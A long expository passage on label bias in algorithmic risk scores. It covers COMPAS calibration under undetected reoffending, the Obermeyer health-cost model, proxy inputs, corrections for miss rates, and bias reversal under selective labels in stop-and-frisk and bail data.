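Equivant defends COMPAS on the grounds that its scores are calibrated, but a small number of undetected reoffenders could change this result. Using arrests as the outcome, Fogliato and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants with the same score. They then looked for the smallest number of white defendants who would have to have reoffended without being arrested for a significant difference to appear. Twenty were enough if all of them had a score of 8, where the recorded gap was already largest. Thirty were enough when the researchers assumed that no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score had gone undetected.

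Those are worst cases, in which the least possible hidden offending changes the test's result. A second test, based on a regression, gives a better idea of how much hidden offending would normally matter. COMPAS could fail this test at an α of 0.04 under some arrangements of the hidden recidivists, and at about 0.07 under all of them. Clerical mistakes alone may bring α close to 0.04. When ProPublica checked 400 of its cases, it found that 3.75% had been matched to the wrong criminal records, although only some of those mistakes would have hidden a reoffender.

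A sound risk score can also look biased when the police fail to arrest some reoffenders. The team built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that it overestimated white offenders' chance of rearrest. An agency might respond by lowering white offenders' scores, which would widen the racial gap. Yet the apparent bias would vanish if the police had missed just 6.9% of the white reoffenders. The agency would need some reason to think the police had missed fewer than that before it lowered the scores.

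### When a better measure exists

Researchers can do more than calculate bounds if they have a second measure of the outcome that does not share the label's error. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such a measure to study the health-care model described earlier, which predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The researchers obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

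The model was fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model did not use race as an input, and a validation study based on costs would have found little wrong with it.

The risk score was badly biased when judged by patients' health. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Yet among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients.

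The researchers measured the effect in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The simulation produced the larger change partly because it used patients' actual conditions, which a model can only predict.

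Changing the label made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The patients picked by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those picked by the health model. This is a loss only for a hospital that wants to find expensive patients rather than sick ones. Doctors' judgement changed the share of Black patients much less than the label did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each score level.

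The better label is still imperfect because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients with poor access to care may therefore be sicker than their records show. The laboratory results are harder to dismiss, and they show the same pattern.

Such a check is seldom possible in criminal justice, because no agency records each defendant's offending independently of the police. Victim surveys count crimes but do not name the offenders, and surveys of drug use are not linked to risk scores. Researchers can ask defendants about their own offending, but people awaiting trial have good reason not to answer honestly. Convictions and prison terms are not independent measures either, because both normally begin with an arrest.

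### Testing what else a score predicts

Even without a better measure of reoffending, researchers can check whether a risk score predicts something it should not. Psychologists say a measure has discriminant validity if it tracks what it is meant to measure more closely than it tracks other things. A depression questionnaire, for example, should track depression more closely than it tracks anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for risk scores.

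The analyst chooses one outcome that the score may acceptably predict, such as rearrest, and one that it should not predict, such as being Black. The analyst then uses a separate set of cases to convert the score into a probability for each outcome. Each person receives a penalty for each outcome, which is larger the further the predicted probability is from the truth. The score passes only if the penalties for the acceptable outcome are lower by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the score may be invalid or the sample too small.

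COMPAS did not pass the test for either race or age. For race, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference if the score predicted race at least as well as it predicted the outcome) was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025. For being under 25, the p-value was close to 1. Coston says the age result casts doubt on whether COMPAS does more than identify young defendants, but stresses that neither result proves the score invalid.

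The age result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalties depend on how common an outcome is. Coston's other example, a model that predicts law students' grades, shows this. In those data, 93% of students are white and half have above-median grades. With a useless score, the analyst would predict a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades for every student. The average penalty on Coston's logarithmic scale would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the score would appear to predict race much better than grades. The test converts scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, but that doesn't remove this difference.

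The same problem affects COMPAS and age, since only about a fifth of the defendants were under 25. The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and the results are less worrying by this measure. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. It therefore predicts rearrest only slightly better than it predicts youth or race, which is a reasonable cause for concern. The concern is much stronger for the law school model, which had an AUC of 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades.

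Even a clear pass would not rule out label bias, because the test assumes that rearrest is an acceptable outcome. A score that perfectly reproduced the biases of the police could easily pass. Coston acknowledges this and recommends using the test alongside other checks.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Fairness constraints are rules imposed on a model, such as a requirement that it label an equal share of each group high risk. Critics often argue that these constraints lead to deaths or reduce public safety. If the unconstrained model is the most accurate one available, any constraint that changes its predictions must add errors, and some of those errors will lead courts to release dangerous people.

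*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, replies that this argument relies on accuracy measured against the wrong outcome. If arrests exaggerate one group's offending, a constraint can make a model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. The logic is sound. In the earlier example of groups A and B, which reoffended equally often, a model that rated them as equally risky would appear less accurate when tested against arrests, even though it predicted reoffending more accurately.

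The article's evidence from COMPAS is much less convincing. Its first finding is that Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. This estimate comes from three causal inference methods that reweight or match people so that the groups compared have similar ages, criminal histories and other recorded characteristics. These methods can identify an effect of race only if the data include everything else that differs between the groups and affects the score. COMPAS also uses interview answers, which are missing from the dataset ProPublica built from scores and public records, so those answers could explain some of the gap. A gap in scores also wouldn't show by itself that the scores were wrong about reoffending.

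The second finding is that AI models amplify the bias in their training data. Here the article repeatedly and wrongly calls ProPublica's data the "COMPAS training dataset". The scores in the data date from 2013 and 2014, but Northpointe had published a study of the instrument's accuracy in 2009, and researchers at Florida State University had tested it in Broward County in 2010. The developers therefore cannot have derived the original formula from the people in ProPublica's data.

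Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a regression to predict whether a person had a COMPAS score of 6 or more. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have such a score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. They attribute about a fifth of the resulting bias to the model. But the regression was trained to imitate COMPAS, so the experiment compares COMPAS with a copy of it and cannot show how much COMPAS adds to the bias in arrests. Some exaggeration of group differences is also normal when a model makes yes-or-no predictions. If 60% of a group have high scores and the inputs don't distinguish between its members, the model will make the fewest mistakes by predicting a high score for all of them.

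Finally, a constraint made the shares of people called high risk almost equal across groups. Accuracy, which still meant agreement with the COMPAS score, fell by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. When the predictions were compared with ProPublica's follow-up records of new arrests, the constraint raised the total number of errors from 321 to 424. It is hard to tell what kinds of errors these were, because the article defines a false positive in one place as a low-risk person called high risk and in another as a high-risk person called low risk.

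Neither comparison measures accuracy for reoffending, which is what the argument is about. The authors concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and say it is useful to know how biased arrests are. Knowing this is essential, because the degree of bias determines whether the constraint helps or harms. They also want courts to focus on violent crime, where the FBI data suggest that arrests may understate Black people's relative offending. A constraint designed to offset the opposite bias could make predictions of violence less accurate.

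Fogliato and colleagues provide somewhat better support for the general idea. They compared COMPAS and an ordinary regression with two models trained under fairness constraints, setting each to classify about 30% of defendants as high risk. For the first two, no arrangement of hidden white recidivists with an α up to 0.2 could equalise the true error rates. For the constrained models, equality became possible once α exceeded 0.08. At an α of 0.12, one of them came close to equal error rates if a third of the hidden recidivists had high scores. A constraint based on arrests can therefore also improve fairness with respect to offending, but the comparison does not establish that it will, or how it would affect accuracy.

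Another reply to the critics avoids the problem of biased labels. Emily Black and colleagues, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argue that developers can almost always build several equally accurate models from the same data, and that some will treat the groups more equally. A developer who looks for such a model may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, even as measured by arrests.

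### Correcting the labels

If researchers knew the miss rate, they could correct for it during training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. One correction, which Fogliato and colleagues take from earlier work on faulty labels, leaves the loss unchanged for people without an arrest and replaces it for people with one:

adjusted loss = (loss if the person reoffended − miss rate × loss if the person did not) / (1 − miss rate).

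With a miss rate of 50%, the adjusted loss for an arrested person is twice the loss for a reoffender minus the loss for a non-reoffender. Each arrested reoffender stands for one other whom the police missed, so the formula counts the arrested person twice and cancels the loss from one reoffender wrongly recorded as a non-reoffender. Averaged over many cases, the adjusted loss equals the loss the model would have had with perfect labels.

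The other correction changes the weights of the two kinds of error. If the police miss half of all reoffenders, a person with a 25% chance of arrest has a 50% chance of reoffending. The threshold for calling someone high risk should therefore drop from a 50% chance of arrest to 25%. The developer can do this by giving three times as much weight to missing a person who is arrested as to flagging a person who is not.

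Both methods assume that the miss rate is the same for everyone in a group, whatever their offence, age or neighbourhood, and that the developer knows the rate or can estimate it. Estimating it from arrest records requires a further assumption about offending. One approach assumes that each group includes some people who are certain to reoffend, so if the highest predicted chance of arrest in a group is 85%, the police must be missing 15% of that group's reoffenders. Another makes the stronger assumption that people's recorded characteristics determine exactly who will reoffend.

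When the researchers tried both methods on the COMPAS data, the estimates differed widely. The first method gave miss rates of 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants, depending on the model. The stricter method gave about 55% and 43%. Since 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, these rates imply that either 46% or 86% of white defendants reoffended. The researchers attribute the gap to assumptions that are unlikely to hold and models that predict poorly. They still used estimated miss rates to reweight the data, and COMPAS again passed the calibration test. That result offers little reassurance because the estimates are so unreliable.

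Assuming a constant miss rate would remain a problem even with better estimates. Arrest rates vary between cities, as in Memphis and Nashville, and the racial bias in arrests runs in opposite directions for drug offences and assaults. A single correction for each race would treat drug and assault arrests alike, so it would adjust at least one of them in the wrong direction.

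## Criminal history, neighbourhood and other inputs

A developer who cannot correct biased labels can still choose the model's inputs. Living on a heavily patrolled street, for example, may raise a person's chance of being caught without making them more likely to offend, but a model trained on arrests will still use it to predict risk.

Using past arrests as an input introduces the same distortion a second time. Suppose two people each commit eight offences before their assessment and eight afterwards, and police arrest the first for half of these offences and the second for a quarter. At the assessment, the first has four past arrests and the second has two. Afterwards, the first is arrested four more times and the second twice more. The new arrests appear to confirm that the person with the longer record offends more, although both committed the same number of offences.

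### Why deleting race is not enough

Risk-assessment instruments generally leave out race, but their other inputs usually contain much of the same information, a problem researchers call redundant encoding. In a segregated city, for example, a person's address is a good clue to their race. A model that gives weight to addresses where arrests are common can therefore produce racially skewed scores without inferring anyone's race.

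Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, estimated the size of this effect for COMPAS, using scores and court records from Broward County and census data on where defendants lived. Differences between neighbourhoods accounted for 19% to 24% of the gap between Black and white defendants' scores. Yet adding neighbourhood data to a model of recidivism changed the share of correct predictions by no more than 0.04 percentage points. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Jabri had to infer what determined the scores, and neighbourhood may be a proxy for interview answers about friends and drug use. Still, an input that adds so little accuracy, even in predicting arrests, is hard to defend if it widens the racial gap.

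Redundant encoding does the most harm when the labels are biased too. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added bias to the training data of seven datasets, including COMPAS. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how well the other inputs revealed group membership. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than they had expected from the research literature, while biased labels combined with revealing inputs did far more. However, the unaltered COMPAS labels still record rearrests, so for that dataset the experiment measures only the harm from the added bias.

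### When an input makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available input can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. Many developers do this because they expect useful inputs to improve the predictions and useless ones to get weights near zero.

Consider two people with three past arrests each. The first lives where half of offences lead to an arrest, so three arrests imply about six offences. The second lives where a quarter do, so three arrests imply about twelve. Suppose the average in both places is four offences, and that people tend to move halfway back towards the average in the next period. The first person will then commit about five offences and the second about eight, but police will arrest the first about 2.5 times (half of five) and the second about twice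 (a quarter of eight). A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. If the developer adds neighbourhood, the model predicts arrests better by raising the score of the first person, who commits fewer offences.

Leaving neighbourhood out avoids making the error worse but does not fix the scores, since the second person should have the higher one. The example also complicates Mayson's point that letting a formula weigh arrests differently by race would lower Black defendants' scores. If police arrest Black people more readily both before and after the assessment, a model trained on those arrests could use race to raise their scores instead.

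The general result compares two models trained on the proxy label Y. One uses the inputs X and predicts Ŷ(X), the average of Y among people with those inputs. The other also uses a further input Z and predicts Ŷ(X,Z). The theorem gives the difference between their average squared errors when the test is the true outcome Y*:

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y* | X)].

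E means an average, Var measures how much a quantity varies, and Cov is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the left side is positive, adding Z has made the predictions of offending worse. The first two terms on the right give the improvement in predicting arrests, which is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people who are alike on X, those with higher predictions actually offend more. If they don't, adding Z can only make the predictions of offending worse, and the better Z predicts arrests, the worse they get.

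There is a simpler test when the larger model is linear in Z, meaning that Ŷ(X,Z) = f(X) + cZ for some constant c. A developer should then leave Z out if

E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)] is zero or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(Y, Z | X)].

An input should be removed if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Neighbourhood meets this condition in the example because, among people with three past arrests, those in the heavily policed area will be arrested more often but commit fewer offences.

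An input does harm if its covariances with the true outcome and the proxy have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when they have the same sign. Putting the linear form into the theorem shows that, when both covariances are positive, Z does harm whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy. Unlike the sign test, this test requires arrests and offences to be on the same scale. An input can therefore be a real sign of offending and still make the predictions worse, because the model gives it too much weight.

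The difference between the two tests can be large. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a population in which β is the strength of neighbourhood's effect on offending, and the other links, including the effect of policing on arrests, are set to 0.4. Adding neighbourhood as an input always improved the predictions of arrests, but for small values of β it worsened the predictions of offending. The covariances in the paper's 2023 preprint imply that the signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09. By the wider test, including neighbourhood does harm until β reaches about 0.38.

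These problems arise only when the label's errors are correlated with the inputs. If the errors are random and unrelated to every input, adding more inputs generally helps, as developers assume.

### Two case studies

To try the rule on real records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it with the formula

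P(new offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere, and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if the arrest was elsewhere. If ρ is −0.5, the chance in a heavily policed district is 31%.

The simple model ranked people better by their simulated offending whenever ρ was negative, and the complex model did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. This confirms that the problem can arise with realistic arrest data, but not that it does, because the researchers chose ρ themselves. They also set the weight on past arrests to roughly what it is for predicting rearrest. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the distortion in criminal history and tests only the effect of adding location.

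The health-care data discussed earlier allow a better test because they record both patients' costs and their illnesses. (The public version is synthetic, built to preserve the statistical patterns of the original.) The researchers compared two models that predicted future costs. The complex model used 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past costs, while the simple one used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model selected more of these patients and more Black patients than the complex one did.

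Here a simpler model was both more accurate and more equal, without new labels. But the researchers removed all 22 inputs at once, so the result does not show which of them had made the predictions less accurate and less equal. Past costs are the most likely cause, because they relate to future costs as past arrests relate to future arrests.

### The relation nobody observes

To apply the rule, a court needs to know how neighbourhood relates to offending, but without data on the true outcome it can only calculate how neighbourhood relates to rearrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, simulating it under a range of assumptions, or reasoning from what is known about how the labels arose. The last two rely on judgement instead of data, and developers often hope to avoid judgement by giving everything to the model.

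There are arguments for and against using neighbourhood as an input. The paper cites studies of drug dealing in Seattle and of speeding tickets, which found that enforcement varied by place even after accounting for offending. But places may also affect behaviour. Jabri cites evidence that people who move to a new neighbourhood after prison are less likely to return to crime. If such a study measures reoffending by arrests or returns to prison, lighter policing may explain some of the improvement.

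The racial effect of a location input is equally uncertain. Memphis police made arrests for simple assault only about half as often as police around Nashville, so three such arrests imply nearly twelve incidents in Memphis but fewer than six in Nashville. If people in the two cities commit assault about equally often, a model that uses city as an input would wrongly lower the scores of people in Memphis, where offenders are disproportionately Black. The input would again make the model worse, but in Black defendants' favour. A general ban on location inputs would be easy to enforce, but its effect on racial gaps would vary by offence.

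### The case for criminal history

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, found that past arrests did not predict poorly or mean different things for different groups, which suggests that they record more than policing. They studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer. They matched 16,537 Black offenders with the same number of white offenders by age, sex and type of offence, and followed everyone for at least a year.

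The instrument has a maximum score of 18 points, 9 of them for criminal history, a category that includes past arrests, past violence, violations of supervision and being young. This category alone predicted a new arrest with an AUC of about 0.7 for both Black and white offenders. Similar total scores also corresponded to similar rearrest rates in the two groups. Among people classed as moderate risk, 49% of Black offenders and 48% of white offenders had a new arrest, and 16% and 14%, respectively, had a new arrest for violence.

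Black offenders scored 7.4 points on average and white offenders 6.2. Criminal history accounted for 66% of that gap, and employment and education for another 28%. Within criminal history, the number of past arrests contributed the most.

Harcourt has called criminal history "a proxy for race". Skeem and Lowenkamp reply that it would be a proxy only if race were the stronger predictor of rearrest and criminal history added nothing to the prediction. Criminal history had a correlation of 0.21 with a new violent arrest, compared with 0.05 for race. They instead describe criminal history as a mediator, a variable through which race is connected to rearrest, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of that connection.

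This refutes the claim that the instrument is a disguised measure of race, but it doesn't show what past arrests measure. If two groups offend equally but police always watch one of them more closely, past arrests will still appear to mediate between race and rearrest. They will also predict rearrest well within each group, because some people in each group offend more than others.

The researchers anticipate this objection, which they call "bias predicting bias", and offer three answers. First, criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both groups, but this would also happen if the difference in policing were stable. Second, items such as unemployment and drug use improve the prediction further, but these may also affect a person's chance of being caught. Third, and more convincingly, similar instruments predict offences that people admit to or that acquaintances report,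 so the scores must capture some real differences in behaviour. This doesn't show how much of the racial gap in scores those differences explain.

Their figures on violence also support their case. If drug policing had inflated Black offenders' records while arrests for violence tracked behaviour more closely, Black offenders should have had fewer violent arrests than white offenders with the same score, but they had slightly more. Some other disadvantage could have offset the inflated records, but the finding suggests that any net overstatement of Black offenders' risk of violent arrest was small in this federal sample. It is much weaker evidence about instruments that predict arrest for any offence.

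Skeem and Lowenkamp also warn against removing every contested input except criminal history, which judges tend to accept because it bears on blame. A broader set of inputs usually predicts rearrest better and is less closely tied to race. Their advice can conflict with the theorem because they use rearrest to evaluate inputs. Including employment, for example, could reduce the racial gap and improve the prediction of arrests while giving a court little information about offending.

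### Limiting a model to a rubric

The theorem gives the conditions for dropping an input but no practical way to choose one. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes starting instead with a list of things experts consider relevant. The researchers tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding up to 2.5 points on average to men's scores and subtracting the same amount from women's.

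A common way to train a model on essays and reference letters is to convert them into embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise a text but have no individual meaning. The researchers measured the resulting bias by switching names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and comparing the predicted scores. In their set-up,

bias = bias with correct labels + 2b × gender signal,

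where b is the average number of points added for men and taken from women. The gender signal is how far the switch changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. For the embeddings it was 0.91, so almost all the bias in the labels passed into the predictions. If either b or the gender signal is zero, nothing passes through. This helps explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels and revealing inputs did so much more harm together. At the highest level of bias, the model's top fifth of applicants included almost no women.

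Removing names and pronouns still left a model able to identify an applicant's gender from the texts with an AUC of 81%, down from 99.6%. The rubric approach replaced the embeddings with 396 items on topics such as courses, grades and work experience, which a language model scored for each application. The AUC for gender fell to 62%, and switching the signs of gender had virtually no effect on predictions. The rubric model also selected the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Combining the rubric with the embeddings improved predictions of the biased labels but worsened predictions of the true scores, as expected from the theorem.

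This success depends on the added bias being tied to gender and to nothing in the rubric. In another simulation, the labels unfairly rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men hold. Those degrees were rubric items, so the model learned to reward them too, and the quality of the selected class fell as the reward grew. Criminal justice looks more like this second case, because any rubric that judges drew up would include past arrests, which carry the effects of unequal policing into the score.

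### More biased labels

Extra cases can do harm in the same way as extra inputs. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases to have labelled next. They used American census data from 1994, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. They imagined an employer who wanted to measure skill but used income as the label. To represent true skill, they relabelled randomly chosen women as positive until the rates for men and women matched.

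The model started with labelled data on ten people and added one person at a time until it had 200. One method chose each new person partly to reduce the gap between men and women. The model was at first more accurate for women when predicting recorded income, and the difference shrank as intended. But it was less accurate for women from the start when judged by the true outcome, and that difference grew. A model that learned recorded income perfectly would be wrong about the true outcome for roughly a fifth of women and no men, so the model moved closer to that result each time it got better at predicting the labels.

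The pattern recurred with 1,471 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. The researchers deliberately created a worst case by using, for each post, the label from the available coder who was most biased against African American English. Both experiments therefore show what can happen, not how often it does. But they also show a danger in collecting extra data for the group a model serves worst. In the earlier experiment, the model appeared to serve men worse than women when tested against the recorded labels, so a programme guided by that test would have collected more data on men.

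## When past decisions determine whose outcomes are known

In the active learning experiments, an algorithm chose which cases to label. In criminal justice, police officers and judges make that choice as a side effect of their work. Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying drugs or a weapon only if they search that person. Bail decisions also hide outcomes, as in the Kent County data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice. Banks, employers and universities don't see how the applicants they reject would have done.

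With selective labels, every recorded label may be correct, but the people who have labels may not be typical of the people the model will score. In *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2020) show that if officers search Black pedestrians too readily, a model trained on those searches can learn the opposite prejudice, even though it may seem obvious that it would learn the same one.

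### Three models of the same searches

The officers in Rambachan and Roth's model see more than they write down. Their records contain facts such as a pedestrian's age, race and location, but they also watch how the person behaves. From all of this, an officer estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband, and searches if

P(contraband | everything the officer sees) ≥ c − τR.

R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. The number c is the cost of a search relative to the value of a find, and τ is the extra reward a biased officer gets from searching a Black person. Economists call this bias taste-based discrimination. A larger τ lowers the threshold for searching Black pedestrians but not white ones.

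Suppose a group of Black pedestrians have identical records, but half carry contraband with probability 0.30 and the other half with probability 0.10. In this example, only officers can tell the halves apart. If c is 0.20, an unbiased officer searches only the riskier half, while an officer with a τ of 0.10 searches everyone. A data scientist who sees only the records must give everyone in the group the same prediction, which depends on the label and the cases she uses.

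| What the model predicts | Cases used | Unbiased officer | Biased officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | People searched | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Being searched | Everyone stopped | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Searched and contraband found | Everyone stopped | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The top row is an example of bias reversal, in which more bias in past decisions makes the model more favourable to the group discriminated against. The additional people whom the biased officer searches are less likely to be carrying anything, so they bring down the share of searches that find contraband. In general,

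prediction = true average risk + average excess risk of the people searched,

where a person's excess risk is the officer's estimate minus the average for people with the same record. For the unbiased officer this is 0.20 + 0.10, and for the biased officer it is 0.20 + 0. Lowering the bar adds only people with less excess risk than those the officer was already searching, so the prediction can fall or stay the same but never rise.

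The effect can be large enough to reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose the white pedestrians in the same place are just like the Black ones: half have a 0.30 probability of carrying contraband and half have a 0.10 probability. The biased officer searches only the riskier half of the white pedestrians, so the model predicts 0.30 for white pedestrians and 0.20 for Black ones. If the police then searched everyone with a score above 0.25, they would search every white pedestrian and no Black ones, although the two groups carry contraband equally often.

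The other two rows show bias inheritance, in which the model becomes harsher as the officer becomes more biased. A model that predicts searches learns the officer's lower threshold for searching. Hiring software often uses this kind of label, because a company's files show whom its managers chose. The model in the bottom row counts everyone the officer did not search as having carried nothing. Extra searches can then only add finds, which raises the predicted risk.

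Arrest labels work like the bottom row, which limits how far bias reversal could apply to an instrument such as COMPAS. People who reoffend without being arrested count as non-reoffenders, just as unsearched pedestrians count as innocent. Reversal could still arise from judges' decisions about which defendants are free to be rearrested. A single dataset can contain both effects, which work in opposite directions.

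### When bias removes people from the data

An officer biased against Black people searches more of them and so creates more labels for them, while an employer with the same bias hires fewer Black applicants and so creates fewer. Rambachan and Roth show that a model trained on the performance of those hired still favours Black applicants more as the employer's bias against them grows.

Suppose half of a group of applicants have an 80% chance of doing well in a job and the other half have a 40% chance, and that interviews reveal which half each applicant is in. If an employer hires all of them, 60% of the hires will succeed. If it hires only the better half, 80% will, and a model trained on that data will predict an 80% chance of success for every applicant from the group. Bias therefore makes the predictions less accurate, whereas it made them more accurate in the search example. The error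 here favours the applicants. Conversely, if a university lowers its bar for one group, a model trained on its students' grades will make less favourable predictions for that group.

Bail resembles hiring in that a judge who is biased against Black defendants releases fewer of them. If she releases only the safest Black defendants, few of them will miss court, and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of the Black defendants she detained.

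### What the theorem needs

Bias reversal requires the decision-maker to act on information missing from the data. If officers used only what they recorded, everyone with the same record would have the same estimated risk, and lowering the bar would not change the find rate among those people.

The result also requires an accurate record of what each search found. An officer who plants drugs on Black pedestrians, or ignores drugs carried by white ones, introduces label bias. Officers must also discriminate by setting a lower bar for searching Black pedestrians. Random mistakes do not change the conclusion if they are unrelated to a person's actual risk and have a reasonably regular distribution. But Rambachan and Roth note that the conclusion might not hold if officers rely on stereotypes or are worse at judging one group than another.

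The basic model also uses race as an input. If the developer removes race but the other inputs reveal it completely, the predictions stay the same. This reverses the usual worry about redundant encoding, because here a model that can reconstruct race may be more favourable to Black people. If the other inputs reveal race only partly, the effect can go either way. Suppose a biased officer searches additional Black pedestrians, mostly in an area where nearly everyone is white. The low find rate from these searches will reduce the predictions for that area, and most of the people who benefit will be white.

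The theorem compares a model trained on biased decisions with the same model trained on less biased ones, and even the more favourable of the two may be unfair. Rambachan and Roth take no position on which scores are fair. They argue only that if the model trained on biased searches is unfair to Black people, the one trained on unbiased searches must be at least as unfair, since it is harsher to Black people and treats white people the same. This is sound as a comparison of models, but it leaves out how the police obtained the data. For every 100 Black pedestrians in the example, the biased officer searches an additional 50, and 45 of those 50 have nothing on them.

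Which model earns a firm more can depend on how prejudiced its past hiring decisions were. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits of a firm that hires from a disadvantaged group using either a model of past employees' performance or a model of past hiring decisions. The firm earns more with the performance model, which reverses the bias in the group's favour, as long as prejudice in the past decisions stays below a certain level. Above that level, it earns more with the hiring model, which inherits the bias. A likely reason is that a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group, so the performance model overestimates how well other members would perform. The comparison covers only the firm's profits, not the effect on applicants it wrongly rejects.

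### A simulation with stop-and-frisk records

To see whether the three patterns appear in realistic data, Rambachan and Roth used records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops that led to a search, because only a search shows whether someone was carrying contraband, and limited the data to Black and non-Hispanic white people.

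They split these searches into two sets. On one set they trained a regression to predict contraband from the recorded facts and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. In the other set they treated searches with a low predicted chance of finding contraband as if they had never happened, using different cut-offs for Black and white people. They always kept half the searches, but the share of those kept that were of Black people varied from 80% to 95%. They then trained the three kinds of model on the altered data without the officers' reasons, which stood in for information that only the officer has.

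As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black people fell into the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted, among people who were searched, whether the search found something. More Black people fell into the top half when the model predicted whether a person would be searched, or whether a person would be searched and something found. All three results match the theory.

Unlike the theorem, the simulation kept the total number of searches fixed, so every extra search of a Black person meant one fewer search of a white person. The bar for searching white people therefore rose as the bar for searching Black people fell, which would tend to raise white people's predicted risk and may explain some of the apparent reversal. The researchers also created the bias using a rule that matches their model, so the simulation does not show that the city's real searches produced bias reversal.

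### Learning from lenient judges

Researchers can learn about missing outcomes from bail courts because judges differ in how many people they release. In New York City, a rota assigns judges to shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge largely by chance. Differences between the judges' results therefore come mainly from the judges rather than their defendants.

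*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences in leniency between judges to compare judges with an algorithm. Outcomes are known only for defendants whom a judge released, so researchers can check the algorithm's decisions to jail some of those defendants, but not its decisions to release people the judge jailed. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The algorithm picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If fewer did so than among the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the stricter judge.

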